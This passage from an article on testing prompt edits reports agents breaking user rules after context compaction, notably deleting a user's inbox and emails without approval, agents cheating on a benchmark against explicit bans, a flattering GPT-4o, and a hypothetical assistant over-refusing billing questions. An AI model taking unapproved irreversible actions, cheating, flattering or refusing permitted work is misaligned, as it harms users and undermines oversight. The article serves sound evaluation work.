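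Compaction should therefore not affect a hotfix in the system prompt if the software protects system messages. But companies also keep rules in policy documents, memory files and skills, and products differ in what they reload after compaction. Claude Code restores most of the text it loads at the start of a session, but not the CLAUDE.md files in subfolders or the rules that apply only to certain files. It also restores skills, but shortens large ones to fit a limit. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must survive compaction to the project's main CLAUDE.md. Developers can also forget to preserve instructions, as Google may have done with the Gemini CLI summary format that has no field for saved preferences.

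A summary has little room for old rules. When Cim and colleagues had four open-weight models summarise texts of different lengths, the summaries averaged 48% of the original length for texts of about 2,000 tokens, but 3% for texts of about 98,000 tokens. Asking for a very detailed summary hardly changed this. Ten summaries of the same long text also varied widely in length and content, so a rule that survives one compaction might not survive another compaction of the same text.

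### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, posted that she had told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can act on a user's accounts. Business Insider's headline quoted her, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini".

A single incident can't show how often this happens or what causes it, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

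The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary still contained the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of these (8%). In the 75 sessions where it did not, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%).

Wang and colleagues also tried restating the instruction in the user's first message after compaction, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Errors in the summaries may explain some of these failures. In one failed session, the user had asked the agent to suggest deletions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads such a summary still has the instruction to wait, but it also has a false account of what the user wanted.

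### How often rules disappear

Chen's main experiment tested nine rules on seven models. The agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, worked through ordinary tasks, and then got a request that would break the rule. A program checked what the agent tried to do. With the rule still in view, the agents never broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

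The model that writes the summary seems to matter more than the model that reads it. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of episodes. When GLM-5.1 acted on summaries written by DeepSeek, it broke the rules in 53%. A company that uses a cheaper model for summaries should test that model as well as the agent.

The effect of compaction also depends on the type of rule. It raised violations of ordinary company policies by 50 points, but violations of basic safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models have learned many of those norms in training and tend to follow them without a reminder, but training could not have taught them that a particular company has a $100 spending limit.

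Chen's 30% depends on how short the summaries are. Agents broke the rules in 7% of episodes when summaries were limited to 300 words and in 28% when the limit was 15. Few developers would summarise hours of work in 15 words. Repeated compaction is a more realistic danger. In a separate test, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

Wang and colleagues covered more kinds of conversation, inserting 15 different user instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. Labelling an instruction as important helped, but in conversations with many tool calls, one summariser still kept only 38%, up from 24%. Salle and colleagues, by contrast, found that summaries of real programming sessions kept 81% of what users had asked for.

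| Study | Instructions | Share kept in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 instructions inserted into long conversations | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 instructions from real software bug reports | At most 28.6% |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating on a programming task | About 69% after one compaction, 36% after ten |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from real users of Claude Code | 81% |

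The lowest figure probably exaggerates the problem. Wang and colleagues made ordinary chats long enough by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. A summariser could reasonably drop an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applicable, and retention was worst in these chats. The bug reports don't have this flaw, but most of the summarisers in the study were open-weight models well behind the leading ones. The 81% comes from real work with a commercial product, but it covers only 44 sessions and one compaction for each instruction. The figure was 75.5% when a second model judged the same summaries.

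### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues also measured how compaction affects agents' work on three demanding benchmarks, which involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs and training small models. They varied how often the software compacted conversations by setting the threshold at values from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 on the research-paper benchmark at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

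Later summaries also left out more of the program-rebuilding task's three rules, which banned copying the original program, banned using the internet and required original work. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the 30th 2.65, even though the models had explicit instructions to include constraints. Models differed widely. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

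An agent can lose these rules and still score well because the benchmark measures the finished program. The goal never changes, and the agent's work is saved in files it can reread after compaction. If a summary omits a feature, the agent may rediscover it from those files, but it can't rediscover a ban on using the internet because nothing in a half-finished program shows that the ban exists.

The real programming sessions showed the same pattern. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary mainly includes what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without an instruction to leave one folder untouched.

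They didn't measure whether the users of those sessions were harmed. In the program-rebuilding task, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why they began. The evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour comes mainly from the other two studies. Chen had three models judge whether the rule had survived in each of 81 summaries, and by majority vote it had in 18. The agent broke the rule in none of those 18 cases, but in 40% of the 63 where it had disappeared.

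### Storing rules apart from the summary

Software can prevent summaries from losing rules by storing the rules separately, leaving them out of the text to be summarised, and inserting them again word for word after every compaction. Chen calls this *constraint pinning*. In Chen's main experiment, it reduced violations from 30% to zero and added an average of about 47 tokens. The agents didn't become too cautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was present in an uncompacted conversation.

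Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well, and a company that controls its own system prompt can do this without new software. Pinning is more useful for instructions that arrive during a conversation, which a developer can't know in advance. The software then has to recognise which sentences are rules. Chen's experiment supplied the rules ready-made, so it doesn't show how well software can recognise them.

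Wang and colleagues did test it, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the software added to the end of the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation. To test obedience, they asked another model to choose between two actions, only one of which complied with the instruction. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, barely better than guessing, and 93% to 96% with the list.

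The 13 sessions with deleted emails suggest that choosing between two written options is easier for a model than remembering an instruction in the middle of a task. Irreversible actions therefore still need the kind of approval check that PocketOS lacked.

A list of rules also needs maintenance. Suppose a broadband customer says, "Don't change my plan until I've spoken to my wife," and an hour later writes, "She's happy, go ahead." The software has to remove the first instruction or mark it as fulfilled. Otherwise, the next compaction will bring it back, and the assistant may refuse to make a change the customer has already approved.

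## Which tests would catch a bad prompt edit

The broadband company could catch that refusal in advance only with a test conversation long enough to trigger compaction, not with an eval made of short, separate questions. Long, careful testing can also miss faults. In April 2026, Anthropic released an edit to the Claude Code system prompt after weeks of tests had shown no regression, then withdrew it four days later because the models had become worse at coding.

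### Twenty-five words between tool calls

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, which made it better at hard problems but used more output tokens. Before releasing it in Claude Code, Anthropic tried to shorten the model's output through training, product changes and new instructions. One added line limited Claude to 25 words of text between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

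While investigating complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic ran more ablations on a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the company removed the line on 20 April. It concluded that the line had hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes".

Anthropic doesn't explain how a word limit could make code worse. One possibility is that the text between tool calls helps the model as well as the user. For example, writing a few sentences about what a test result means may help the model choose its next step.

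The original tests had several weaknesses. They apparently didn't include the eval that later showed the drop. Many employees were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, not the one customers had. A 3% drop is also small enough to be mistaken for normal variation between runs.

Users' complaints weren't much help either, because two other faults had been causing complaints since March. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. Both faults were gone by the time the length limit went live, so they can't have masked its effect directly. But they had affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish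 from ordinary variation in feedback. A complaint on 17 April would have looked similar to the earlier ones.

Releasing the line with a new model made the cause even harder to identify. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, calls changing the model and prompt at the same time the riskiest kind of change. It recommends testing the new model with the old prompt before changing the prompt. The length limit also reached people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had written it for Opus 4.7's habits.

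Anthropic withdrew the line quickly, but the evidence against it is incomplete. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3% drop and doesn't say how many tasks the eval contained or how many other lines it tested. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the withdrawal, and who got better results with a script that counteracted them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script addressed five problems at once, including advice not to reread files, so its success doesn't show that the brevity instructions caused the problem. Withdrawing the line was still sensible, since the main drawback was longer replies.

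Anthropic then announced tighter controls:

- a broad set of evals, run separately for each model, for every change to the Claude Code system prompt
- continued ablations to find out what each line does
- new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit
- written guidance that a change meant for one model should reach only that model
- a waiting period, more evals and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable
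- more employees using exactly the version that customers have

Three months later, Willison asked the Claude Code team whether it could be completely confident that a prompt edit had improved the product. "We don't have complete confidence," Cat Wu replied. The team uses outside evals it trusts and a larger set of its own. These mainly measure capability, such as whether Claude can fix a bug and pass all the tests given a full description of the task. The team is also building evals for behaviour that annoys people, such as telling them to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. It chooses these by working down a ranked list of users' complaints, and Wu said coverage was incomplete.

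This method depends on somebody complaining first. It should stop old faults from returning, but a prompt edit can cause a fault that no user has reported yet.

### How many tasks reveal a 3-point fall

Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of its test tasks, and a new line in the prompt reduces its true success rate to 67%. These figures are assumptions, since Anthropic didn't publish its scores. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when an edit has no effect. The number of tasks needed is approximately

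n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here d is the size of the fall, 0.03, and v measures how much the results vary. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

If the tester runs the old prompt on one set of tasks and the new prompt on another, v is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.431, and the formula gives about 3,750 tasks for each version. Much of the variation comes from one set happening to contain harder tasks than the other.

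Running both prompts on the same tasks removes that source of variation, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Only tasks where the two prompts get different results now matter. If these make up 10% of the total, then 6.5% of all tasks go from solved to failed under the new prompt, and 3.5% go from failed to solved. v is then 0.10 − 0.03², or 0.099, and n falls to about 860.

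The 10% may be too optimistic for coding agents, which often get different results on the same task even when the prompt is unchanged. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies that two runs of an unchanged agent would disagree on roughly 22% of tasks. The table shows how the number of tasks depends on the rate of disagreement and the size of the fall in score.

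| Fall from 70% | Separate tasks for each version | Same tasks, results differ on 10% | Same tasks, results differ on 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,300 per version | 7,800 | 17,300 |
| 3 points | 3,750 per version | 860 | 1,900 |
| 10 points | 350 per version | 70 | 165 |

A company with 200 test tasks can therefore detect a severe drop in performance, but it could easily miss a 3-point drop.

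Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token, doesn't remove the variation between runs. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The agents looked in different places, and only one fixed the bug. Small numerical differences in the computers that run a model can cause this. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the scores, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured.

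Repeating each task helps more. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, answering each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less, because they can't compensate for having too few different questions. Twenty rewordings of one question don't count as twenty questions either, since a model that fails one will probably fail the others. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the margin of error tripled once Miller accounted for this.

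The machines used to run a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that giving an agent more computing resources raised its score on a coding benchmark by 6 points, with the same model and tasks. The article recommends scepticism about differences of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. A company testing a prompt edit can easily match them by running both versions on the same machines at the same time, which is much less risky than comparing today's score with last month's.

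Before testing an edit, a company can also compare two sets of answers that the same model gave with the old prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test. If the procedure finds a significant difference between the two sets, something is probably wrong with the procedure. The company can use the same runs to measure how often results differ by chance, and replace the assumed 10% with its own figure.

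### Removing one line at a time

In an ablation, like those xAI ran on Grok's prompt, the tester runs the complete prompt and a copy without one line on the same tasks, then compares the results.

Testing many lines produces false alarms. Suppose a prompt has 40 lines and none of them affects the score. At the 5% level, each test of removing a line has a one-in-20 chance of showing a significant effect, so on average two lines will appear to matter (40 × 0.05). If the 40 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A developer who deletes whichever line looks worst may remove a harmless or useful instruction.

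*evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing evals, includes two statistical corrections for the false alarms that come from testing many lines. Under Holm's method, the lowest p-value among the 40 lines must be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, instead of 0.05. This raises the number of tasks needed from 860 to about 1,800. Testing every line at the 5% level and then retesting the suspicious ones on new tasks usually takes less work. The first round would produce two false alarms on average, and the second would reduce that to 0.1.

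Removing one line from a prompt shows only what that line does while the others are still there. Suppose one line limits Claude to 25 words between tool calls and another tells it not to explain its decisions. If either line alone is enough to make the code worse, removing just one changes nothing, so both seem harmless.

Finding such cases requires removing lines in pairs, and there are too many pairs to test. Mason divided the Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks, which form 1,540 pairs (56 × 55 / 2). Testing every pair on 860 tasks would take 1.3 million runs and would still miss effects that depend on three or more blocks. Covering every combination of kept and removed blocks would mean testing 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, versions of the prompt.

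*Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) suggests testing a sample of the block pairs, chosen at random or favoring blocks that are close in meaning. It also mentions covering designs, which remove many blocks at once in a planned pattern. For 56 blocks, nine test prompts are enough for every pair to appear in all four combinations (both blocks present, both missing, and each one without the other). But each test prompt lacks roughly half the text, so the model may behave differently than it would with the real prompt. For a hotfix, it makes more sense to start with the lines that cover the same subject or the same part of the answer as the fix.

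### Averages, scores and lenient judges

An edit can raise the average score and still damage part of the product. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied two edits that the developers of a small coding agent had made to its prompt. The study ran the old and new prompts on 500 bugs from 12 Python projects. An algorithm had sorted the bugs into groups of five to 19, based on whether the agent succeeded with the old prompt and how it behaved, such as how much testing it did.

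| Edit | Solved with old prompt | Solved with new prompt | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded the instructions for submitting finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Replaced a strict text format for commands with tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The first edit looks like a harmless clarification. It told the agent to submit when it had finished all its work, not just its code changes, and warned the agent that it couldn't continue working after submitting. It also renamed the submission command. The 5.8-point drop is large compared with the usual variation between runs, so it is probably real.

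The other edit greatly improved results overall, but a fifth of the groups got worse. Some of these declines may be due to chance, because Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if it had even one more failure than before. An unchanged agent run twice would also do worse on some groups the second time. A developer should rerun a group that seems to have got worse before trying to fix it.

CASPER is mainly meant to find damaged groups without running every task. It runs one to four tasks from each group with the new prompt, then uses the results and the agent's logs to predict which groups have got worse. A developer who checks those groups first finds the damaged ones sooner. On a measure of how quickly the damaged groups are found, CASPER beat a random order by 34% to 49% for the first edit and by 27% to 44% for the second. The method needs data from earlier changes whose effects are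 known, and Muse and colleagues have tried it only on programming. A company with a few hundred support questions can get much of the benefit by sorting them by hand into subjects such as invoices, offers and router faults, and scoring each subject separately.

A test that records only the final decision can also miss a change. Lin and Liu tested an agent that rates how well a candidate matches a job from 1 to 5, then makes a recommendation. When they added an irrelevant job category to a shared rules file, the average rating rose from 2.72 to 2.89. No recommendation changed, so a test of the recommendations alone would have missed the increase. Adding 200 lines about judging recipes had no detectable effect.

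This is weak evidence that unrelated instructions interfere with each other. The experiment used 12 job descriptions and one model, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.03 to 0.31, which nearly includes zero. The new category also went into a table that directly affects the rating, so it wasn't entirely unrelated. But recording the rating takes no extra work, and a shift in it can reveal a problem before any decisions change.

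Many companies use another language model to mark the answers, because a program can't judge whether a reply is helpful. Results from Harada and colleagues suggest that such a judge can become more lenient as the number of rules increases. This is a serious problem when the edit being tested adds a rule, because leniency mostly cancels out in a comparison only if it is equal for both versions.

| Rules in the prompt | Answers that obeyed every rule, checked by a program | The same, judged by GPT-4o |
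|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The true rate fell by 36 points when the number of rules doubled, but the judge's marks showed a fall of only 16. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may mark more accurately. A company can check its judge by having a person mark a sample of answers from both versions of the prompt. If the judge marks one version more leniently than the other, its comparison can't be trusted.

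### Testing the invoice fix

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without evals discover problems only after release, and that "fixing one failure creates others". Put together, the findings above suggest the following order of work for a hotfix:

1. Reproduce the fault with the same prompt, model and software that customers use.
2. Write a test for it, and make sure that the current prompt fails.
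3. Run the old and new prompts on the same tasks at the same time, several times each.
4. Include legitimate requests close to the new rule, old incidents and long conversations, and repeat the tests on every model the company uses.
5. Remove the new line, and then related lines, to see what each one does.
6. Decide what result will lead to the edit's withdrawal.
7. Release the edit to a small share of users, and withdraw it if that result appears.

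Suppose the broadband company's assistant promises an expired discount in one out of every 20 conversations about offers. An employee who asks about the discount once will probably get a correct answer and may conclude that the customer who reported the problem was mistaken. The employee would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). One correct answer after the edit is almost no evidence that the edit worked, because the old prompt also gave a correct answer 19 times out of 20. If the new prompt gives 59 correct answers in a row, the company can be reasonably sure that the fault now occurs less than 5% of the time.

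A program can mark this test, but an assistant told "Never discuss prices" would pass it easily. To reveal the damage, the tests should also include requests close to the rule, such as questions about a puzzling invoice, the difference between monthly and annual plans, a refund, or an old voucher. Somebody other than the rule's author should write them, because the author was thinking only about offers. If the assistant used to explain 95% of invoices and now explains half, ten to twenty different invoice questions will probably be enough to show it, whereas finding a 3-point fall would take hundreds of tasks.

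The long conversations should include the customer who asks the company not to change a plan and later approves the change. In one version, the customer should approve the change before a compaction and repeat the request to go ahead after it. The company should also run the same tests on any cheaper model it switches to at busy times, since that model may ignore a rule that the main model follows too strictly.

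The next test is ablation. If the assistant explains invoices again after "Never discuss prices" is removed, that line was the cause. The replacement proposed earlier has two instructions, one to explain any charge on a bill and another to offer only the discounts on the current list. The company should also test the second instruction alone. If the assistant still explains invoices and offers no expired discounts, the first instruction may be unnecessary, and leaving it out would shorten the prompt.

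Suppose the company has 10,000 conversations a day and its trial release uses the new prompt in 2% of them, or 200. If 5% of those are about bills, the trial will include about ten such conversations on the first day. The company could withdraw the edit if the assistant refuses two or more legitimate questions about bills that day. If the edit makes the assistant refuse half of such questions, the company has about a 99% chance of catching the problem. If the true refusal rate is still 1%, the company has about a 0.5% chance of withdrawing a good edit.

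A trial of this size would take about ten days to detect a small loss, such as a fall from 70% to 67% in the share of problems solved, even with everyone else's conversations for comparison. A waiting period before a full release is therefore useful. The customers in the trial should be a random sample, because employees or volunteers may ask different questions.

The tests should stay in use afterwards. Anthropic recommends in a training course that the team responsible for an incident write an eval for it, and that the eval stay in the set permanently. It also advises running the whole set on a schedule and whenever somebody changes an agent's instruction files. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new model or an updated collection of documents can change an assistant's behaviour while the rest of the software stays the same.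 A new list of offers is therefore another reason for the broadband company to run the discount tests.

If an employee keeps rewording a rule until every test passes, the wording may work on those questions but fail on others. To check for this, the company can set some questions aside and use them only to test the final version.

### When a fix can't wait

One objection to this much testing is that it removes the main advantage of editing a prompt, which is speed. A ten-day trial would have been too slow for OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's prompt in April 2025, because the flattering model was already affecting users.

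When a fix is urgent, a company can run the quick tests first and leave the ablations, the long conversations and the search for small losses until the edit is live. It can run 59 discount questions and 20 invoice questions in parallel, so those tests may take only minutes once they are written. Writing them takes longer, which is a good reason to prepare questions about the most common requests before an emergency.

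The team also has to compare the harm done while it tests an edit with the harm a bad edit could do. Suppose the broadband company's assistant promises an expired discount in one out of every 1,000 conversations, or ten a day. During two hours of testing, it would make about one more wrong promise. Releasing "Never discuss prices" without tests would stop the promises, but if the assistant then refused half of all questions about bills, it would turn away 250 customers a day. A wrong promise may cost the company more than a refused question does, but probably not 25 times as much.

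If the assistant is telling customers to open a router that is still plugged in, the company should ban it from discussing repairs at once and test the ban while it is live. One more wrong answer could kill somebody, whereas a clumsy ban would only be a nuisance. The company should also set the ban to expire at a chosen time, perhaps the next morning, unless someone has reviewed the test results by then.

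If the fault began with a recent change, restoring the previous version is usually safer than hurriedly adding a new rule, because the company already knows how that version behaves. Anthropic did this with the length limit, removing it as soon as an eval showed the drop. If every earlier version has the fault, the company can switch off the affected feature or send those conversations to a person until it has tested a fix.
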